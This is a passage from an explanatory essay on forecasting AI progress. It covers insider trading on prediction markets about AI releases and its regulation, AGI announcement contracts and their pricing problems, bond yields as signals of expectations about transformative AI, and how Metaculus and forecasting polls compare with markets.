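People betting for fun lose 5 cents a contract on average. If half of them leave, insiders place 10 of the remaining 55 orders and the gap between buying and selling prices grows from 10 cents to 18, which may drive out still more people. Buyers of unlikely outcomes overpay by a larger proportion. When insiders place a tenth of the orders, a contract worth 5 cents costs about 6 cents, about a fifth more than it is worth.

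The insiders' knowledge still affects the price, because each purchase raises the market maker's estimate. Five purchases in a row raise it from 50% to 73%, but the other traders' sales keep lowering it. If the release is coming, the estimate takes about 110 orders on average to reach 90%, and an obscure AI contract may not get that many in a month.

An outsider could spend $180 on research to learn whether the chance is really 70% or 30%, then trade 1,000 contracts at the market maker's price before it moves to the outsider's estimate. If nobody fears insiders, the market maker buys and sells at 50 cents. The outsider then expects to make 20 cents a contract, or $200, and keeps $20 after paying for the research. If the market maker charges 55 cents and pays 45, the expected gain falls to $150. The outsider would lose $30 by doing the research, and so doesn't do it.

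Whether insiders make the forecast worse depends on when they trade. With the research and no insiders, the price is 70 or 30 cents all month, for an expected Brier score of 0.21. With insiders and no research, the price stays at 50 cents until the insiders trade, for a score of 0.25 up to that point. If they make the price perfect one day before the month ends, the average score over 30 days is 0.242, which is worse than the 0.21 without them. They would have to trade about five days before the end to make up for the lost research. If insiders trade in only half of such markets, they would have to do so nearly ten days before the end.

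The result changes if outsiders have little to discover. If research could only show that the chance is 55% or 45%, insiders who traded only seven hours before the end would make up for the lost research. Insiders are therefore most likely to improve forecasts of things that outsiders can't research, such as the exact day of a launch. They are more likely to make forecasts worse when careful outsiders could forecast well themselves, for instance by comparing published test results.

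### What a few hours' warning is worth

A jump in the price before an announcement gives outsiders the news early. Anyone who watched the market on the ChatGPT browser could have learned of the launch up to 40 hours ahead. It is hard to think of an important decision this would have improved. A rival might have rushed its own announcement, but a firm choosing an AI supplier would have lost little by waiting two days. People outside Google had even less need to learn early who the year's most searched person was.

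Nechepurenko proposes a score for how much information leaks into a price, the share of the price's total movement that comes before the news is public. Suppose a contract opens at 20 cents, trades at 80 just before the company announces a launch, and pays a dollar. Of the 80-cent rise, 60 cents came before the news, so the score is 75%. It would be 75% whether those 60 cents came ten minutes or ten weeks before the announcement. The score can help identify suspicious markets, but it doesn't measure how useful the early information was.

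Insiders could be much more useful on longer-range questions about AI capability. Researchers at an AI company see test results for unreleased models, and they know which promising methods have failed. If their trades moved the price of a contract on next year's capabilities from 40 to 55 cents, governments and businesses would have months to respond.

Insiders have little reason to bet on longer-term questions, however. An employee who knows that a launch is two days away can buy a contract at 20 cents and collect a dollar that week. An employee who sees a 55% chance of a capability next year and buys at 40 cents has an expected profit of 15 cents, but must tie up the money for a year and has a 45% chance of losing all of it. Either bet could get the employee fired, but only the launch bet is almost certain to make money.

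The known cases fit this reasoning. Nechepurenko collected eight publicly documented episodes of suspected insider trading on Polymarket and found that such cases systematically involve contracts on whether something will happen by a deadline, where knowing the timing is profitable. The episodes were not concentrated in the largest markets, and trading volumes ranged from $148,000 to $2.57 billion.

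An AI company that wants the public to know how capable its unreleased models are can publish its test results directly. One that prefers secrecy will probably forbid its staff to trade on what they know, and most will probably comply. The price would then depend on employees who are willing to break the rules, which is a poor basis for a forecast that governments might use.

### A firm's own knowledge and an employer's secrets

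Commodity markets have never required traders to have equal information. A grain company that knows its own harvest is poor may generally buy futures before anyone else finds out. Similarly, a data center operator could sell futures on computing power because its own chips were idle. If such trades were banned, hedging would be almost impossible, since hedgers usually know their own business better than the people they trade with. The US stock market is stricter, because a company and its executives generally may not trade its shares on important news they haven't made public.

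The CFTC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, prohibits trading on important nonpublic information when the trade breaches an existing duty. Gesmer Updegrove's *CFTC Targets Alleged Insider Trading on Polymarket* compares the CFTC's case against Spagnuolo to the misappropriation theory in securities law. Under this theory, an employee who secretly trades on an employer's confidential information defrauds the employer, which owns the information. The theory doesn't depend on whether the trade made the price more accurate or what the people on the other side lost.

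The CFTC's case against the former congressman George Santos was different because the information was his own. He traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while making public statements that shaped what other traders expected. Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* points out that people can't misappropriate their own plans, which is presumably why the CFTC alleged manipulation instead of insider trading.

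By the same logic, an AI company that bet on its own release date would be using its own information. It could still face a manipulation charge if it misled the public about its plans or moved the date to win the bet. An employee who made the same bet without permission would probably breach a duty to the company.

Exchanges can set stricter rules. Kalshi bars trading by employees and affiliates of a contract's "source agency", the organization whose information decides the outcome, as Seward & Kissel's *When Content Becomes Confidential* explains. In Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* contracts, the source agency is the AI company, so the rule appears to exclude all its staff, even those who know nothing about the launch. In a contract on the Arena leaderboard, the source agency is Arena, so a Google engineer could bet on Google's model unless the engineer had inside information or another rule forbade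 it.

Polymarket no longer welcomes insiders as openly as Coplan did in 2025. It has since said that insider trading has "no place" on its platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*. After the Google engineer was charged, Polymarket's chief legal officer pointed out that Polymarket had cooperated with the investigation.

Many employers were slow to write explicit rules. Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, banks and other firms for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) and found that few had them. OpenAI updated its policy to explicitly ban staff from using confidential information on prediction markets, then fired the employee who had done so. Google had no comment in March, but by May it was calling such bets a serious breach of its policies. In November, Apple restricted its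 employees' use of prediction markets, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO* describes a different safeguard that Anthropic considered, which would require all employees to sell stock on preset schedules so that they couldn't time sales to unpublished news. These schedules would not stop an employee from betting on a model's release date.

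### Charges and new rules in 2026

In March 2026, the CFTC's enforcement director, David Miller, called it a "myth" that the law permits insider trading in prediction markets, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The first American charges followed in April, when prosecutors and the CFTC accused a US soldier, Van Dyke, of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026) reports that Van Dyke allegedly spent about $33,934 and made over $400,000. At those figures, he would have paid an average of about 8 cents per contract if each one paid out a dollar.

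Debevoise warned in *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) that the same legal theories could apply to corporate secrets, and the Google case came a month later. By September, a KPMG employee reportedly faced charges over bets on companies that the accounting firm audits (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). Nobody appears to have faced charges over a bet on an AI model's release.

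The legal theory is still new. A commodities fraud charge requires a future, an option or a swap, and a swap can be a contract that pays out depending on an event with commercial consequences. Carlton Fields' *DOJ and CFTC Run New Routes to Pursue Insider Trading Case* explains that the CFTC relies on the search rankings' effect on Google's profits. The release of a leading AI model has clearer commercial consequences than a list of popular searches, so prosecutors might find it easier to argue that a contract on a release is a swap. Federal courts have disagreed about whether sports contracts are swaps. If an event directly affects a listed company's finances, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, may also be able to act. In June 2026, the two agencies asked for public comment on when the SEC has authority.

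In February 2026, the CFTC withdrew a 2024 proposal for a blanket ban on contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity. According to Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, the agency approved a rule on 4 December for deciding whether contracts in these categories are in the public interest, and the rule takes effect 60 days after official publication. Contracts on AI release dates don't obviously fall into any of these categories.

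A data-reporting rule that the CFTC approved on 23 November matters more for insider trading. From 29 January 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Investigators could compare these records with a list of a company's employees. But the rule may not help with offshore trading. Van Dyke, for example, allegedly used a virtual private network to reach Polymarket's offshore platform.

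On 3 December, the CFTC also proposed restrictions on how prediction markets attract customers, including limits on advertising, "risk-free" bonuses and credit-card deposits. If these work, fewer people will bet for fun. The remaining insiders would then place a larger share of the orders, and in Glosten and Milgrom's model, market makers would respond by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Better enforcement could offset this by removing insiders too.

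## Markets on artificial general intelligence years away

Contracts on leaderboards and release dates usually settle within months. Traders can also bet on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as smart as a person, which may be years away. Asterisk lists the dates of major AI milestones among the new information prediction markets could supply. A good forecast of AGI would be more useful to a government than a good forecast of next month's leaderboard.

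In late 2025, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI within the next year at 11% to 15%, The Information reported. Traders on Manifold gave AGI about even odds of arriving before 2036. The contracts pay on different events, so these are not forecasts of the same event by two dates.

### Announcing AGI and achieving it

The cryptocurrency wallet Solflare lets its users trade Kalshi's contracts and reproduces their rules. Two of these contracts depend on what companies say about their systems, and nobody tests the systems. The contract in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* pays if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI, and the one in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* pays if any company explicitly says it has. A claim to have an "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" system doesn't count.

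A company can announce AGI without having built it, or build it and keep quiet. The chance of an announcement is therefore

P(announces) = P(AGI) × P(announces if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announces if no AGI).

Suppose OpenAI has a 5% chance of building AGI within a year and would announce it half the time. If it doesn't build AGI, it has a 10% chance of announcing AGI anyway. The chance of an announcement is 2.5% + 9.5% = 12%. Now suppose OpenAI has an 11% chance of building AGI and would certainly announce it, but has a 1% chance of announcing AGI if it hasn't built it. The chance of an announcement is again about 12%, although AGI is more than twice as likely.

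*Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a market of this kind probably overestimates OpenAI's chance of actually achieving AGI. Traders also have to consider the company's reasons for using the term. In the comments on Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, one trader thought a claim unlikely because OpenAI reportedly needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI. Another replied that OpenAI only had to claim AGI for the market to pay out. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft about AGI has since ended, according to Value the Markets' *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI*. A change like that can move the market's price even if OpenAI's models stay the same.

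Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* comes closer to measuring capability. Among other conditions, it requires one publicly demonstrated system to match human experts in at least five fields and learn new tasks from minimal instruction. The price was 50%, but only ten people had traded.

| Contract | What makes it pay | Price of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI | 12% before 2027 (June 2026) |
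| OpenAI, Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 (undated) |
| Any company, Kalshi | A company explicitly says it has achieved AGI | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 (undated) |
| Any AI system, Manifold | A system meets a list of capability tests | 50% before 2030 (undated) |

The real-money market on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 was small. By June 2026, 504 traders had exchanged a total of $78,000 on Polymarket's contract, and about $9,000 of liquidity was available, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. A contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of that month had already reached $1.82 million.

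The Manifold figure for 2036 should also be read with care. About 1,100 traders in Manifold's *AGI When?* have bet on the year in which an AI system can pass a demanding Turing test, where judges question humans and machines by text and try to tell them apart. Manifold has at different times displayed an "expected" year of 2031, 2036 and 2046. That year is a weighted average, and traders treat 2049 as "2049 or later". When the displayed year was 2031, one trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%.

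An average of 2036 could likewise come from a 68% chance of 2030 and a 32% chance of 2049 or later. If the even odds around 2036 came from this display, traders may have thought AGI much more likely than not by 2036.

### Whether it happens and when

Kalshi has markets on whether OpenAI will announce artificial general intelligence before each of three deadlines, a set that *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) calls a deadline ladder. The price for the last deadline implies a 44% chance of an announcement before 2030. Dividing the two earlier prices by 44% shows that, if the announcement comes before 2030, it has a 34% chance of coming before 2027 and a 59% chance of coming before 2028.

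Fan and colleagues score a ladder by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On Kalshi's prices, an announcement in 2027 had a probability of 26% − 15% = 11%, which is 44% × 25%. So if one came that year, the score would be

log₂ 0.11 = log₂ 0.44 + log₂ 0.25 = −1.18 − 2.00 = −3.18.

The first part scores the forecast of whether the announcement happens, and the second scores the forecast of when. A perfect score is zero, and most of the loss here comes from not knowing the date.

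Across 338 Polymarket ladders on geopolitical conflicts, prices gave 0.25 bits of information a day about whether an event would happen, compared with a forecast based on how often events with similar deadlines had happened. One bit is the gain from doubling the probability given to the actual outcome. Prices gave only 0.04 bits a day about when the event would happen, compared with a forecast that spread the same total probability evenly over the remaining days. About one eighth of the information concerned timing, and almost all of that appeared once the event already looked likely.

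The US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026 is an example. A week earlier, the contract for a strike by the end of the year traded at 75 cents and the one for a strike by 28 February traded at 20 cents. By the day before the strike, the February contract had fallen to 7 cents.

Traders won and lost more money on when events would happen than on whether they would. A small group of large accounts seemed to have some skill at timing, but their recent trades didn't help predict whether an event was days away beyond what current prices already showed. These estimates are rough because the ladders cover only 45 storylines, and the margin of error for the timing information includes zero.

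The one-eighth figure may not apply to AGI, which is a different subject with much longer deadlines. But much of the disagreement about AGI is about timing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected an AI that can learn as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, according to The Information. A market that is good at predicting whether something will happen but poor at predicting the date would do little to narrow that range.

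### The cost of waiting four years

Even over one year, a savings account may pay more than betting against an overpriced long shot, and a longer wait makes the bet less attractive. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening within four years and a Yes contract on it costs 10 cents. Buying No at 90 cents gives an expected payout of 95 cents, a return of about 1.4% a year. A bond yielding 4% a year would turn 90 cents into $1.05 over the same period.

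At that bond rate, No is worth buying only below 81 cents, so Yes could stay near 19 cents before correction paid. On the other side, Yes is worth buying only below 4.3 cents. In general, if p is the true chance, r the yearly bond rate and T the number of years, nobody gains by correcting a price between

p/(1 + r)^T and 1 − (1 − p)/(1 + r)^T.

The width of this range is 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T, whatever the true chance is. At 4% a year, the range is a third of a cent wide for a contract that settles in a month, 14.5 cents for four years and 32 cents for ten. For an unlikely event, most of the range lies above the true chance, because the person betting against it puts up most of the dollar. Low-priced contracts on distant AI breakthroughs are therefore more likely to be overpriced than underpriced.

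The speculator could sell early. If the price of Yes fell from 10 cents to 5 within a year, No would rise from 90 to 95, a gain of 5.6%. But other traders would have to correct the price, and they have the same reason not to.

Kalshi's contract on whether any company will announce artificial general intelligence may show the effect. The prices for the last two deadlines, 71% and 73%, imply a 2% chance that the first announcement comes in 2030. That is suspiciously low, since the contract's prices imply a 7% chance for 2029. A trader who thinks 2030 is more likely than that can buy Yes for the later deadline and No for the earlier one, which costs $1.02 in total. The pair pays $2 if the first announcement comes in 2030 and $1 otherwise. The trader is in effect betting 2 cents on 2030 and tying up another dollar, which could earn 17 cents in interest over four years, so even someone who thought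 the chance was 10% might not make the trade.

Paying interest on positions reduces the problem, and Kalshi has done so. In the four-year example, if a platform paid 3% a year on the purchase price while bonds paid 4%, speculators would leave prices of up to about 9 cents uncorrected, rather than 19 cents. If the platform paid the full 4%, they would correct any price above 5 cents, before fees.

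Interest at the bond rate doesn't compensate the best traders, though, because they can earn more elsewhere. Someone who can earn 15% a year on short contracts wouldn't bet against Yes until its price rose to 46 cents without interest, or about 40 cents with 4% interest.

Exchanges list contracts that run far longer than this. The dataset *kalshi scraper* records a Kalshi contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before August 2099. In April 2026, Yes traded at 11 cents and No cost 90 cents. The contract also ends if Musk dies. If he died 30 years later without having gone, No would pay $1, while 90 cents in 4% bonds would have grown to $2.92. Without interest on the position, even a trader who was certain that Musk would never go would earn more from the bonds than from buying No.

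### Whether the winner gets paid

A trader who is right about AGI may still lose a dispute over how the market's rules apply. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. When he later appeared in public, it was unclear whether his jackets counted as suits. Polymarket leaves disputes to a vote by owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and voters on the losing side forfeit money to the winners. The voters changed sides several times before settling on No.

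If a suit can cause that much trouble, "artificial general intelligence" will too, unless the contract pays on a company's own statement. Even that statement could be ambiguous. According to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, the rules of Polymarket's OpenAI contract list several sources but no way to resolve conflicts between them.

Astral Codex Ten describes most Polymarket disputes as honest disagreements over unclear rules and identifies only one in which the voting system failed. In that case, people who had bet Yes on a US–Ukraine minerals deal called a vote when few voters were paying attention and Polymarket's staff were out of the office. The contract paid Yes, although the deal had fallen through.

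Even a small risk that the exchange will pay the wrong side is enough to discourage traders from correcting a price. In the four-year example, a 5% risk lowers the expected payout on No from 95 cents to 90.5. The expected profit on a contract bought for 90 cents falls from 5 cents to half a cent, before counting interest.

Traders also risk the platform failing before the market resolves. A 1% chance each year that it fails and loses its customers' money lowers the expected value of a four-year No position by nearly 4 cents. TradeSports, where traders fought off the attacks on the 2004 election market, closed in 2008. On Manifold, a market can run into trouble if its creator leaves. After the creator of *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, traders had to discuss whose criteria to use instead.

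Markets on AGI have a difficulty that election markets don't, because AGI might change what money is worth. A trader wrote under Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, "If such an AGI exists, we're all done for anyways", so there would be no point in having mana. If AGI instead makes everyone rich, an extra dollar will matter less.

Let w be what a dollar is worth to the trader after AGI, compared with a dollar in a world without it. Ignoring interest, a trader who puts the chance of AGI at p will pay at most

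pw/(pw + 1 − p)

for Yes. If p is 30% and a dollar after AGI is worth half as much, that is 18 cents. If it is worth a tenth as much, it is 4 cents. This pushes the price down, while the cost of waiting tends to keep the price of an unlikely event too high, so a reader can't simply add or subtract a few points.

Contracts on announcements mostly avoid this problem, because OpenAI could announce AGI and traders could spend their winnings the next day. A contract that paid only if AI had transformed the economy would better measure what people want to know, but its payoff would be worth less to the winners.

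### Reading AI forecasts from interest rates

People who expect AI to transform the world can also trade on that belief through real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using these rates to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that either greatly accelerates economic growth or causes human extinction.

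Someone who expects to be much richer in 20 years has less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Someone who expects to be dead has little reason to save either. In both cases, borrowers must offer more interest to attract lenders. A standard approximation for the real rate is

r ≈ ρ + γg − ½γ(γ + 1)σ².

Here ρ is people's impatience plus the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of their consumption and σ is their uncertainty about that growth. The parameter γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 2, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the rate by two points, and an extra point of extinction risk raises it by one.

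Chow and colleagues used data from inflation-linked bonds and surveys to support the link between growth expectations and real interest rates. In an earlier post, they noted that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive for decades or markets badly underestimate how soon it will come.

In the second case, a speculator could bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as other investors changed their minds and rates rose, without waiting for AI to arrive. This avoids much of the trouble with AGI contracts, and the bond market is far larger.

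Long-term interest rates, however, are not very sensitive to small probabilities. Suppose a bond makes one payment in 30 years, which will be worthless to its owner if transformative AI has arrived by then. A 50% chance of that halves the bond's price, which adds about 2.3 percentage points to its yearly yield. A 10% chance adds only 0.35 points, and inflation or government borrowing could easily hide a change that small. Low rates would be good evidence that investors don't think transformative AI is nearly certain, but poor evidence that they give it less than a 10% chance.

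Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". An extra dollar matters less to people as growth gives them more of what they already buy, but if growth brings new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, they might want to save more to afford them. A reply in *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepts that investors' beliefs therefore can't be read directly from rates. It argues that an extra dollar would probably still matter less after a burst of growth, so a low rate remains some evidence that most investors don't expect AGI soon.

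Maresca (2025) gives another reason for interest rates to rise early. In the paper's model, households compete to own wealth before transformative AI arrives and accept lower returns on productive capital to do so. Interest rates rise well before any breakthrough, but they no longer match the return on capital, so they measure expected growth less directly.

### Yields that fell when models came out

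New AI models give investors news about progress, so their releases can be used to test the theory. In *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi first looked at major releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that yields on 10-, 20- and 30-year US government bonds fell, typically by more than a tenth of a percentage point. In a simple model, this would mean that investors had come to expect less growth or a lower chance of catastrophe. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in its title with "No".

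In the latest version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), Andrews and Farboodi suggest instead that investors may take transformative AI seriously. They examined 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields still fell and stayed lower for weeks, but the declines were concentrated around releases that counted as good news about the pace of AI, based on a crowdsourced forecast.

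*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) treats the falling yields as a puzzle. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* suggests that yields may be falling because people save more when AI makes their future less certain, and because investors expect AI to improve government finances. PIMCO has an interest in this argument because it manages bonds, which gain value when yields fall. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, co-written by Howard Kung and James Paron, also argues that lower yields need not mean lower expected growth.

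The formula above shows how saving for safety could outweigh the effect of faster expected growth. With γ at 2, one more point of expected growth adds two points to the rate. If people's uncertainty about their own incomes also rises from 10% to 15%, because AI might make them rich or take their jobs, the last term subtracts another 3.75 points. The rate then falls by 1.75 points overall.

Thirty releases are a small sample, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks. But if good news about AI does lower yields, low rates are no longer evidence that investors doubt it. Andrews and Farboodi also needed a crowdsourced forecast to separate good news from bad. Informed investors have far more money in the bond market than in any AGI contract, but bond prices reflect so much besides AI that a reader needs another forecast to interpret them.

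### Why bonds trade 30 years ahead and AGI contracts don't

Commodity futures also trade less at distant delivery dates. Traders in corn and oil concentrate on deliveries in the next few months, and CME Group planned to list its computing-power futures only three years ahead. A miller may want to fix the price of wheat for this winter, but rarely for 2032. Because few hedgers trade distant contracts, speculators have few people to trade against.

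But waiting costs futures traders less. They put down a deposit, often about a tenth of the contract's value or less, and clearing houses commonly accept government bonds that keep earning interest. Someone who buys No on AGI has to pay the full 90 cents. An exchange can't safely accept a small deposit instead, because one announcement could take the position from 90 cents to zero before the exchange could ask for more. Oil prices can also jump overnight, but they rarely move that far.

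Long waits don't always prevent trading. Pension funds and insurers buy 30-year government bonds because they owe money to people 30 years from now, and the bonds pay interest in the meantime. An exchange could also pay interest to traders by investing their money in short-term government bonds. It would still need customers with a business reason to hold AGI contracts, and with $78,000 of trading, there is little sign of them.

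## AI forecasts made without traders

A trader who bets on AGI may have to tie up money for years, but forecasters on Metaculus submit probabilities without staking anything and can't profit from moving a price. Their record is therefore a guide to how good AI forecasts can be without speculators.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus explains that its main figure, the Community Prediction, is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. If Alex says 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, the median is 60%. It would still be 60% if Cedar said 1%, so one person with an extreme view has little influence. In one version of the formula, a forecast's weight is proportional to e^√n, where n is the forecast's position, counting from the oldest. With 100 forecasters, the newest twelve have about half of the total weight.

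In a market, confident traders can bet more, but the Community Prediction doesn't give more weight to someone who researched a question for a week than to someone who guessed. Until November 2024, Metaculus also published the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with better records. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, hardly better than the Community Prediction's 0.108.

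A median is harder for one person to distort than an average, but someone with many accounts could still shift it without losing money, and nobody would profit by shifting it back.

### Paying for accuracy without a loser

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, this rewards honest forecasts, but it punishes confident mistakes more heavily. For a forecaster who turns out wrong, saying 99.9% instead of 99% worsens the Brier score only from 0.98 to 1.00, but worsens the log score from −4.6 to −6.9.

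Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a Peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question:

Peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the others).

If the event in the example happens, Alex scores 83.7, Bailey 40.5 and Cedar −124.2. These scores add up to zero, as traders' gains and losses do before fees, but Cedar loses only points. Tournaments divide a fixed prize pool in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score, and people with negative totals get nothing. If this were the only question in a tournament with a $1,000 pool, Alex would get about $810 and Bailey $190.

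If there were only one question, that rule would encourage forecasters to exaggerate, because a large positive score earns them a lot of money and a large negative score loses them nothing. Over many independent questions, exaggerating lowers a forecaster's total score, so honest forecasting is close to the best strategy.

Hanson's trading program, described earlier, also pays people according to a logarithm, but only for changing the price. If one trader moves the price from 60 to 70 cents, a second trader who also believes the probability is 70% earns nothing. On Metaculus, the second person can copy the first person's forecast and get almost the same score. To discourage copying, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions. Once it appears, anyone can use other people's research without doing their own, which is the problem Grossman and Stiglitz described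 in markets.

Another complaint, which Astral Codex Ten reported about an older points system, is that honest scoring doesn't show forecasters which questions deserve their effort. Under that system, a forecaster could gain points on many questions even by being as wrong as possible. Peer scores remove that guaranteed gain, since somebody has to score below zero. They still give no extra reward for working on the questions a government most needs answered, although a tournament's sponsor can choose the questions. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, people take part for leaderboards, prizes and fun, much like Wikipedia editors.

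### The same questions, traded and polled

The best tests of markets against polls come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. The questions were about world affairs, such as elections, wars and epidemics. In these polls, people state probabilities and are scored on them, whereas opinion polls ask for preferences.

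For *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), the psychologist Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll. The participants forecast 261 events over two seasons. The market used play money and an order book, and the researchers ranked traders by earnings. They ranked poll forecasters, who worked alone or in teams, by Brier score.

Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. The researchers then gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and moved the average further from 50%. With those changes, the team polls were more accurate than the market. Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* quotes Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, as saying that in theory markets should "always win". The comparison left out the project's superforecasters, the top 2%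 of its participants, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

Pushing the average away from 50% may look like cheating, but there is a reason for it. If ten people each have a different piece of evidence that an event is likely, each may cautiously say 70%. Together, their evidence justifies more than 70%. One formula for the adjustment is

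adjusted forecast = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ],

where p is the average and a is a number that the researchers estimate from earlier questions. If a is 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%.

Markets also give more influence to people with good records, who win money and can then bet more. Atanasov argues in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that traders are bad at knowing when they are better informed than everyone else. Poll forecasters who rated themselves as experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than the rest. A trader with the same misplaced confidence would bet too much and add noise to the price.

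The polls had their largest advantage at the start of long questions. Even with play money, traders had to tie up part of a limited balance for months, while poll forecasters didn't. This is encouraging for polls on distant AI milestones, but half of the project's questions lasted less than 82 days, so the tests don't show whether the advantage would last over ten years.

*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared markets with polls on 113 yes-or-no questions, using the same people for both. Before each order, 535 traders in a play-money market had to state how likely they thought the event was. The published Brier scores use a scale from 0 to 2, so the table gives half of each.

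| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---:|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Average of the most recent fifth | 0.125 |
| Same, with more weight on accurate people | 0.109 |
| Same, pushed away from 50% | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the market price and the fully adjusted beliefs | 0.105 |

The fully adjusted beliefs did slightly better than the price, but the difference could be due to chance. Averaging them with the price gave a better forecast than the price alone on 85% of the questions, which would rarely happen by chance. The traders therefore knew things that their trades hadn't brought into the price.

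This is weaker evidence for replacing markets with polls, because the traders saw the current price and the order book when they stated their beliefs. Their answers therefore already included some information from the market. A poll of people who had no market to look at might have done worse.

### Thin markets and the trading program

When an order book has few offers, someone with news may find nobody to trade with at a reasonable price. Hanson's program avoids this problem. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the program improves forecasts. In the project's third season, the researchers randomly assigned 664 people to an order book and 679 to a market run by the program. Both groups traded on the same 147 questions.

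The program's market had a Brier score of 0.106, against 0.123 for the order book (again half the published figures). The order book trailed the program most on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in a question's life. The two were almost equally accurate by the time a question resolved. Hanson's theory predicts this pattern, but the link with the number of traders was weak, and harder questions might explain part of it because people chose which questions to trade.

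The program doesn't need a large subsidy to have this effect. The project set b, which controls how far each trade moves the price, at 250. If each contract had paid one real dollar, the sponsor could have lost at most about $173 on a yes-or-no question that opened at 50%. But a trader who correctly moved the price from 60 to 70 cents would have expected to earn only $5.40, too little to pay for much research. The program mainly made it easier for volunteers to trade on what they already believed.

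The next season's comparison set this improved kind of market against team polls on 136 questions. The researchers ran each method with superforecasters and with ordinary participants:

| Forecasters | Market | Team poll |
|---|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters | 0.087 (122 people) | 0.078 (139 people) |
| Other participants | 0.108 (404 people) | 0.102 (430 people) |

The differences between markets and polls are small enough to be due to chance. Part of the polls' advantage also came from adjusting their forecasts away from 50%. The same adjustment to the superforecasters' market prices improved their score to 0.081.

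Superforecasters made a much larger difference, reducing the average Brier score by about a fifth. In the polls, as few as 24 of them beat several hundred other participants. Most superforecasters had chosen a market or a poll themselves or stayed with the method they knew, so the comparison between their two groups is less reliable than if all of them had been assigned at random. The overall result fits the evidence from Polymarket, where a skilled minority seemed to provide most of the information.

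A sponsor therefore needs a way to find skilled people. Among ordinary participants, poll rankings were more consistent from one season to the next than market earnings, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.20. A single lucky bet can determine a trader's earnings for the season. But trading worked just as well as polling for identifying the very best forecasters. People who qualified as superforecasters by trading did about as well in polls as those who qualified by polling.

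All of these markets used play money and had hundreds of traders, so the results apply better to Manifold than to a busy contract on Polymarket. Atanasov wrote that real money and thousands of traders might change the results.

### The record on AI questions

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed its own forecasts about AI. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction had 0.182, both better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would have scored. An earlier analysis, which used only some of the questions, had called the forecasts "near chance".

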